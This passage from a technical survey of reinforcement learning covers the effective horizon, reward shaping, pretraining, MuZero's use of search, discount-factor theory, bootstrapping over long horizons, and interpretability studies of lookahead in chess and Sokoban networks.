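If the effective horizon captures what makes a task hard, it should also predict the effect of making the task easier. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this first with *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress. They made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks by scoring each state on its closeness to the goal, the number of open doors or the number of objects the agent had picked up. At every step the agent received a bonus equal to the change in score, so walking towards the goal and back earned nothing overall.

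The effective horizon predicted how reward shaping changed learning time for both PPO and DQN. The planning window captured part of the effect for DQN but did worse for PPO. The other three measures don't depend on rewards, so they could not predict any change. The comparison includes only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it leaves out the most valuable use of shaping, making an unsolvable task solvable.

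The other test changed the starting policy. For Atari, the researchers trained networks to imitate recordings of human players. For Procgen, they trained a policy with PPO on 500 other levels. They then started PPO from these pretrained policies in 82 BRIDGE tasks and recalculated the effective horizon using rollouts from the pretrained policy instead of the random policy. The recalculated values accurately predicted how much pretraining changed PPO's learning time. The covering length, the only other measure that depends on the starting policy, gave very inaccurate predictions.

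This result supports the theory's claim that a task's difficulty depends on the starting policy as well as on the environment.

### Full-length games and games of chance

Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate the effective horizon for full-length Atari games because the games have too many states to map. Instead, they compared PPO and DQN with GORP, the algorithm used to define the effective horizon, on deterministic versions of seven games lasting up to 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps. With k = 1, GORP scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. This shows that a one-step search with random rollouts can compete in long games, but it is only indirect evidence that these games have small effective horizons.

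Determinism is a more serious restriction, because an agent in a deterministic game can succeed by memorising a list of button presses. Laidlaw and colleagues later added chance to all 155 tasks with *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% probability at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the one it chose. More than half of the tasks were still approximately solvable with k = 1, meaning that acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. Many more were approximately solvable with k between 2 and 5.

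The researchers then trained four algorithms for 5 million steps per task. GORP solved only 26 tasks, as expected for a method that produces a fixed list of actions. SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network trained on random play, solved 69, while DQN solved 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved and none that both failed. Its learning times also had a higher rank correlation with PPO's (0.83) and DQN's (0.56) than those two had with each other (0.48).

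The researchers tuned PPO and DQN only slightly, but for SQIRL they tried every k from 1 to 5 on each task and searched for the smallest number of episodes that worked. The results therefore show that random exploration and shallow search can solve many of these tasks, but not that SQIRL would be as practical as PPO on a new task. In six full-length Atari games with the standard settings, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

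### Where the predictions are weak

The short episodes in BRIDGE may make shallow search look more powerful than it is. Sixty-two of the 155 tasks last only 10 steps, and some games appear many times at different lengths (Breakout and Freeway eight times each), so the tasks are not independent. The versions of a single game show how the smallest sufficient k changes with length:

| Game | 20 steps | 50 steps | 70 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
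|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 3 | 40 | 74 | 105 |
| Pong | 1 | 13 | 20 | 42 | not in BRIDGE |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 3 |

In Breakout, a random player soon misses the ball, which ends the episode because BRIDGE gives the agent only one life. Random rollouts therefore contain little information about later play, which is probably one reason k grows so large. PPO did not find an optimal policy in any version of Breakout with 30 or more steps. This fits the theory, but it also means that the evidence for shallow search comes mainly from short games.

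However, "not solved" covers both scores near the maximum and scores far below it. In the 200-step versions of the games, PPO scored 24 out of a possible 25 in Freeway and 14 out of 60 in Breakout, and both count as not solved. Random play averages less than 1 point in each. The effective horizon measures how hard it is to find a perfect policy, but most users of reinforcement learning would be content with a very good one.

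The theory also leaves out generalisation, which means applying what was learned in one situation to similar ones. In the 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon predicts about 5 billion training steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 150,000, probably because their networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every rally, whereas GORP learns each time step separately. SQIRL's network can generalise in this way, but the definition of the effective horizon still doesn't account for generalisation.

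Some games are hard even though one step of search is enough, which fits the effective horizon's predictions. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent earns rewards only after a long series of correct moves. In the 15-step BRIDGE version, k is 1, but PPO, DQN and GORP all failed to earn any reward. The upper bound on its effective horizon is 8.2, almost the same as the 8.1 for the 50-step version of Freeway, which both PPO and DQN solved. But Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions and Freeway has 3, so the predicted training time is about 4 trillion steps for Montezuma's Revenge and 18 million for Freeway.

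It is unclear how far the results extend beyond such benchmarks. All of the tasks have a small set of discrete actions, which excludes robots that must choose a continuous force or angle. The designers of Atari and Procgen games also wanted players to make progress, and a score that rises as the player improves gives partial credit that helps random exploration. Tasks outside games may offer less partial credit.

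### Easy to learn does not mean short-sighted

In BRIDGE, tasks that are easy for an algorithm that acts greedily on the random policy's values tend to be easy for PPO and DQN too. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that modern algorithms seem to do little more than this on these tasks, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. PPO's policy soon stops being random, and from then on it learns from the results of its own improved play. Almost any algorithm that explores at random will benefit if an early action clearly affects the final score, so similar learning times do not prove that the algorithms work in the same way.

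The results are even weaker evidence about what a network computes after training. GORP produces a list of actions, which can be carried out without lookahead. A network trained with PPO could play the same moves by recognising familiar positions or by working through future moves internally. The effective horizon would be the same in all three cases because it depends on the task and the exploration policy. Researchers have to examine the trained network itself to find out whether it looks ahead.

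As in the delayed-reward task, a small effective horizon does not imply short-sighted goals. The Atari and Procgen tasks in BRIDGE use a discount factor of 1, so an agent that solved a task had found the best policy for the whole episode. The experiments cannot show whether training produces goals that extend beyond the episode, because nothing the agent does in one episode can affect its reward in the next.

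### Pretrained language models as the starting policy

As with the pretrained game policies, reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model that already produces sensible attempts. If the model solves a maths problem once in a few hundred attempts, training has successes to learn from, whereas random text would almost never contain a solution. The result for the 82 games therefore suggests that pretraining sharply reduces the effective horizon of many language tasks.

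*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) analyses a related idea in the theory of language-model training, where a learner explores by sampling from a pretrained model. A central quantity is *coverage*, which describes how likely the model already is to produce near-optimal responses. Coverage plays a role similar to the chance of success in rollouts from a pretrained policy, but it concerns complete responses, while the effective horizon also depends on how the chance of success changes from one action to the next.

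The best experimental evidence comes from He and colleagues, who turned their theorem about random-policy values into a training method called ROVER. They used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Its average single-attempt accuracy across six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 28.8% to 48.4%. The best of four standard methods, including PPO, reached 41.1%.

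ROVER departs from the theorem in how it collects data and how it estimates values. The model generates its own training answers and gets better at this during training, so the data never come from a uniformly random policy. The random policy appears only in the learning target, which averages the estimated values of all possible next tokens with equal weight. These estimates are differences between the current model's log-probabilities and those of the version that generated the answers. The experiments show that a method inspired by random-policy values can work well, but they do not show that the values of truly random text can be learned or that one step of search explains why other methods succeed.

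He and colleagues also found that models trained with standard methods eventually fell behind the base model as the number of attempts allowed per problem rose to 256. The base model could evidently already produce many of the correct answers, which is when a pretrained policy should help most.

A rough calculation shows why the game results still do not transfer directly to language models. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and the pretrained model succeeds in at least one of 256 rollouts after any token that still permits a correct answer. The bound for tasks with a right answer then gives an effective horizon of at most 1.7. But GORP could need about 100 trillion tokens for this one problem, because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. Practical methods instead sample a few complete answers and rely on the network to generalise, which the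 effective horizon does not account for.

BRIDGE contains no language tasks, and He and colleagues do not estimate an effective horizon for their language tasks. The claim that language models learn well because pretraining shortens the effective horizon is therefore an inference from games and theory. This inference is plausible for problems the base model sometimes solves, but much weaker for problems it never solves.

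## How distant rewards guide an agent that searches only a few steps

GORP learns about a distant reward by playing every trial through to the end of the episode. Most deep reinforcement learning agents instead estimate each state's value and correct it using the estimate for a slightly later state, a method called bootstrapping. After enough corrections, the estimate one step ahead reflects rewards that may be hundreds of steps away, so an agent that searches only a step or two can act on them. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are, and accurate estimates become harder to learn as tasks grow longer.

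### How bootstrapping moves a reward backwards

The simplest form of bootstrapping, temporal-difference learning, makes one small correction after every step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

V is the agent's current estimate of the value function, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the brackets add up to the target, which is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. The agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards this target. DQN does much the same with a Q-function, using the highest Q-value in the next state.

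Suppose a chain has four states, A, B, C and D. At A, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 2, or go on to B. From B, the only path leads through C and D, and leaving D earns a reward of 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is ½, and all estimates start at 0. The agent explores, so it sometimes goes on from A even when stopping looks better.

| Trips down the chain | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Estimate for D | Going on from A (0.9 × B) |
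|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 | 3.65 |
| Very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 7.29 |

The first trip changes only D's estimate, because no other step brings a reward. On the second trip, the agent moves from C to D, whose estimate is now 5, and raises C's estimate to half of 0.9 × 5. B's estimate first changes on the third trip, but stopping at A still looks better. After the fourth trip, going on is worth 2.28, so a one-step comparison at A favours going on towards the reward of 10, even though the agent never searches as far as C or D.

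On a chain of 1,000 states, this procedure would need about 1,000 trips before the first state's estimate changed. Agents can speed it up by adding up several observed rewards before using an estimate. With three observed rewards per update, the target for B on the first trip is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so B's estimate rises to 4.05 and going on from A looks better after a single trip. These *n-step returns* depend less on estimates that may be wrong, but more on the actions the agent happened to take during those n steps.

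### How MuZero combines search with learned values

MuZero, a DeepMind system, combines bootstrapping with an explicit search. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, but it searches with a learned model instead of the true rules of the game that AlphaZero used. The model takes a hidden state (a set of numbers that a network computes from recent observations) and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. To guide the search, the network also outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value estimate.

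Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. Convert the latest observations into a hidden state, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. From the root, follow the action with the highest score at each state until the path reaches an action that the search has not tried there.
3. Use the model to predict the reward and the next state for that action, and add the new state to the tree with its policy and value estimate.
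4. Add the predicted rewards along the path to the value estimate at its end, with discounting, and use the total to update the average return of every action on the path.
5. Repeat from line 2 for a fixed number of simulations, then pick a move according to how often the search tried each action at the root.

The score in line 2 is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

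where Q is the average return so far, π is the learned policy's probability for the action, N counts how often the search has tried an action, and c is a weight that changes slowly. The second term favours actions that the policy recommends and the search has rarely tried. Older tree searches judged the end of each path by a random rollout. MuZero uses its value estimate there, so a reward far beyond the edge of the tree can still affect the choice.

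The search also produces the material for training. The policy learns to imitate how often the search tried each action, and the value function learns from an n-step return:

$$z_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n v^{\text{search}}_{t+n}$$

Here $v^{\text{search}}$ is the average return that the search found n steps later. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) used n = 10 and γ = 0.995 for Atari games. Their training horizon, 1/(1−γ), was 200 steps, but they trained the model to predict only five steps ahead, so bootstrapped values had to cover the rest of the horizon.

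### Which uses of search matter

MuZero can use search to compute learning targets, to choose moves while it gathers experience, and to choose moves at test time. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, the maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three simulated control tasks (swinging up a double pendulum called Acrobot, making a cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand). They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

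| Search for learning targets | Search for moves during training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Full | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Full | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Full | Full | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with full search and then played from its policy network without search kept 90.3% of the full score, because the network had learned much of what the search found. The 46.7% in the first row somewhat understates how well one-step planning works, because that version also trained its model to predict only one step ahead instead of five.

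The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Both, no search at test time | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
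| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |

Search at test time generally matters little, but Go and Acrobot are the clear exceptions. It raised the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, from 40% to 72%. In Acrobot, it roughly tripled the score, from 203 to 620, while in Hero it made practically no difference.

### Two steps of search are often enough for training

Hamrick and colleagues tested how deep the search had to go by limiting it to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or leaving it unlimited, with the same number of simulations each time. The agents searched throughout training and then played without search, so the scores measure how good a policy they had learned with each depth limit.

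Search depth made little difference in most tasks. Agents that trained with a two-step search reached reasonable scores even in Sokoban and Go, where people plan carefully, though two steps were not enough to learn the best policy in Go. Deeper search helped in four tasks, with rank correlations between depth and score of 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper search made that agent worse. The other three tasks showed no clear effect.

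In a related experiment, the search compared actions only at the root and then followed moves sampled from the learned policy. This is like GORP with k = 1, except that the continuations come from a trained policy instead of a random one and end in a value estimate. The simplification had no detectable effect in any task except Go.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular benchmark tasks, possibly including Sokoban, may not demand sophisticated planning. The results also come from agents trained on one task at a time, mostly with no hidden information and little randomness. An agent in an unfamiliar situation lacks a well-trained value function, so it might need to search deeper.

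### When more search makes play worse

Once MuZero is trained, more search doesn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score in seven tasks (all except Go) was 4.7 percentage points below the normal level. When the search used the true game simulator instead of the learned model, the median was only about 2 points above normal. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information not shown on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

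Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the learned policy. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. This is the same one-step comparison as in the chain above, but here it performed much worse than following the policy, even with the true simulator. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the value function for actions that the policy rarely takes. The agent had seldom seen where those actions lead, and a single overestimate can make the search pick a bad one.

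One-step search is therefore optimal in theory with exact values, but with learned values it may work only among familiar actions.

Learned models have the same weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero on Atari's Breakout and two simpler control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Its predictions of the reward over a few steps were very accurate, but errors grew steadily as the predictions extended to 5 or 10 steps, even when the agent followed its usual behaviour. Errors were larger still for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. They then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced value estimates with rollouts in the model. Search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than search with the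 true rules. Evidently, the learned policy keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate, as well as saving time.

### Training inside an imagined world

The Dreamer family of agents also learns a model of its environment, but uses it to generate imagined experience for training a policy. The agent then acts directly from the policy, without searching before each move. The imagined sequences have to be limited in length because errors build up as they run. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), Dreamer's value network accounts for rewards beyond the end of each sequence, which makes the agent less short-sighted than a planner that stops there.

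For example, if each imagined sequence lasted 20 steps and a reward were 200 steps away, no sequence starting from the agent's current state would reach the reward. Sequences starting near the reward would raise the values of the states there, and other sequences would then raise the values of states farther back, as in the four-state chain.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft by learning only from recorded data, without practising in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on the raw screen image. This success shows that a policy trained through imagined practice can complete a very long task, but not that credit travelled back over all 20,000 actions, since a long task can contain many intermediate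 steps that an agent learns separately.

### Why a shorter planning horizon can produce better plans

Jiang and colleagues explain why a smaller planning γ can reduce overfitting by counting policies. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed, and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of rules for how actions change the state. With γ = 0 and no ties for the highest reward, the only such policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set, and for γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, provided that the best available reward is not the same in every state. With S = 10 states and A = 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256 out of 1,024.

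They turn this count into a limit on the planning loss, which is the most that the chosen policy can fall short of the optimal one in any state. With high probability, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here γ_eval is the discount factor used to evaluate the policy, γ is the one used in planning, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The planner has n samples for each action in each state, |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with estimated rules, which grows quickly with γ and shrinks with more data.

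With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 but cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200. No policy can earn more than 100 in this case, so the bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In experiments on 1,000 random environments, the best planning γ stayed well below 0.99 on average, even with 50 trajectories, the largest dataset.

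The same trade-off applies to search depth when the simulator is perfect but planning time is limited. Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search on RockSample, a benchmark task in which the agent sees only part of the state and which usually lasts hundreds of steps. They allowed 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. A deep search with few trajectories spreads them over too many possible futures to evaluate any of them well.

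### The Blackwell discount factor

Even with perfect knowledge, a planner gains nothing from raising γ beyond a certain point. In the four-state chain, going on from A is worth 10γ³ and stopping is worth 2, so going on is better when γ is above about 0.58. An agent with γ = 0.6 therefore makes the same choice as one with γ = 0.999, although 1/(1−γ) is 2.5 steps for the first and 1,000 for the second.

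Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call this threshold the *Blackwell discount factor*, γ_bw. Any policy that is optimal at some γ above it stays optimal as γ rises towards 1. They prove that such a threshold below 1 exists in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies in a given state are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies and states, these crossings have a highest γ, above which the ranking of policies can't change. In the earlier fork with rewards of 10, 50 and −50, the preferred branch changes for the last time at γ_bw, which is about 0.72.

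The threshold γ_bw can still be very close to 1. If an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 1,000 more steps, γ_bw is about 0.9993. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general upper limit on γ_bw from the details of the environment, but an agent that is still learning those details can't calculate it.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, compare 1/(1−γ_bw), where γ_bw is the Blackwell discount factor, to Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon. The two can differ as much as possible, as they do in a combination lock. The lock's only reward comes at the end, so the same policy is optimal for any γ above 0 and 1/(1−γ_bw) is 1, but its effective horizon is about T, the full length of the task. The Blackwell discount factor describes how patient an agent must be to prefer the right policy once it knows the consequences,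 while the effective horizon describes how hard it is to discover those consequences by random exploration.

Lefebvre and Durand analyse the same trade-off between neglected rewards and unreliable data for discount factors below γ_bw. An agent with a short horizon loses little reward if its actions barely affect which state comes next. If they have no effect, it loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand argue that hiding part of the state makes tasks more like this, because the agent has less control over what it will observe next. Their analysis supports shorter horizons for many practical problems, although some of their bounds are loose.

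### When longer horizons helped: OpenAI Five

Longer horizons improved the play of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system. Its developers adjusted the horizon gradually during training, along with the learning rate. Berner and colleagues ran their horizon experiment on an agent that already played well because they expected long-term planning from skilled agents but not from beginners. That agent had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, while the discount factor that Raiman and colleagues report corresponds to 14 minutes.

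Bootstrapping was essential to training over such spans. The system learned from slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, so a 14-minute horizon covered about 25 slices. A reward in a later slice could influence an action only through the value estimate at the end of the slice containing that action. The developers first tried waiting for complete games, but these could take up to two hours to run. By then, the network had gone through thousands of updates, and learning from the old data was often useless or harmful.

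Two other facts limit what OpenAI Five shows about long horizons. First, the agent received rewards for collecting resources and killing opponents as well as for winning, so many useful actions brought some reward long before the game ended. Berner and colleagues consider these extra rewards important for successful training. Second, the team trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. They stopped before its horizon reached OpenAI Five's final setting, yet Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Longer horizons helped a given agent, but a cleaner training run made up for a shorter horizon.

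### When bootstrapping breaks down

A longer task requires a longer chain of estimates, and errors in each estimate carry over to the one before it. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem with a version of the combination lock in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The training data covered all states and actions evenly, so the agent did not have to explore.

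One study compared ordinary DQN, which updates each estimate from the next state, with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards first. On locks with 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions' estimates were about equally consistent with their own targets, but ordinary DQN's were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. This can happen when small errors accumulate across updates. If every target were wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, an estimate 4,096 updates from the end would be wrong by about 41. With 64 steps per update, the same estimate would be only 64 updates from the end, and the error would be 0.64. Larger networks and different learning rates brought little or no improvement.

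The researchers found a similar pattern in four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They gave the agents up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods (three that use reinforcement learning and one that imitates the data) solved every task, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Adding n-step returns to one of these methods, without changing its network, substantially improved its results on many tasks.

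Longer tasks also make the policy harder to learn, because the right action can depend on a very distant goal. Park and colleagues addressed both problems with SHARSA, which samples several possible subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a second policy to choose the actions that lead there. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks.

"Horizon reduction" here means using fewer links in the chain of estimates and giving the policy a shorter distance to cover at once, while the robot's final goal stays as far away as before. One drawback is that n-step returns assume the recorded actions were close to optimal within each short segment. Even with a billion steps of data, no method mastered all four tasks.

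## Lookahead inside networks trained to play games

MuZero kept about 90% of its score when Hamrick and colleagues removed the search it normally runs before each move. The network may still have looked ahead internally, or it may have relied on learned rules that link board patterns directly to good moves. To distinguish the two, researchers examine what happens inside trained networks. Much of this work concerns chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

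### Probes and interventions

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers, such as where a piece will move two turns later. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could work out the answer by itself. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the activations of a network with random weights or on the raw board. If the probe trained on the trained network's activations does much better, training has made the information easier to read.

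An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The probe may predict a future move only because that move correlates with something else the network does use, such as a threat already on the board. Researchers can test directly whether the network uses the information with an intervention, in which they change only some activations and check whether behaviour changes as expected.

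Probing a network's activations and editing them can give very different results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to predict which way the agent would push a box from each square, and another to predict which way the agent itself would move. The probes' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false predictions, were 86.4 and 72.3 out of 100. The researchers then edited the activations to change each probe's prediction. Editing the box directions changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49.3% of cases, but editing the agent directions did so in only 7.1%.

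### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a move in the activations of the squares involved.

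The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles that simple rules of thumb would probably not solve.

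In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, the third in the line counting both players' moves. Jenner and colleagues tested in three ways whether Leela represents this third move and uses it to choose the first.

The first test used *activation patching*. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board, for example with one extra pawn, on which the winning move no longer worked. They ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third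 moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The researchers next examined attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. They set this link to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention values. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 is equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

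Other heads link squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles whose best line goes beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that moved there. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, which suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

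A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The patching and attention results make it hard to dismiss the probe's success as a by-product. However, this version of Leela was trained to imitate the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run. Its training therefore rewarded agreement with explicit lookahead, so its own lookahead did not emerge from reward alone. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

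### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, again counting both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The probe was less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than that of a probe on an untrained network, and Cruz puts the limit of Leela's lookahead at about the seventh move.

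Cruz also found signs that Leela evaluates more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activations on the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This would happen if the network compared the two lines.

The mechanism depends strongly on the position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It is especially important when the line ends in checkmate. If the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The head responds to the same pattern of squares whether the pattern occurs in moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5, so the network seems to have learned something it can reuse at different depths.

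Cruz concedes that this could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning. The two are hard to separate, because a network could recognise a familiar tactic and still represent the moves that make it work. The predictions of the two explanations differ most in unfamiliar situations, and Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly changed rules.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

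The chess network Leela sometimes prefers the correct move in an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happens. Nearly half of these puzzles lead to checkmate.

Lookahead worked in these positions too. The landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games. When they edited a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved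 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding lookahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its move, because other influences can outweigh it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent trained only on reward

Sokoban is a better test of whether lookahead can emerge from reward alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning it had no separate model of the environment and no search procedure. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of values for every square. In the main version, three layers process this memory three times before each action, and each pass is called a tick.

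Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and improve with extra thinking time, and their agent did all three. It solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty, and the next-best network failed four times as often. Such results suggest planning, but they don't show what happens inside the network.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this kind. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each prediction used only the 32 memory values that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than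 probes given the raw board.

When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes for the action the agent would take a given number of steps later performed poorly, which suggests that the network stores its plan as a map of routes rather than an ordered list of actions.

The arrows also showed how plans develop from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several routes often grew at once. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the plan matched its later behaviour more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks.

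To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

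| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route (random edits) | Agent pushes a box along the long route (random edits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

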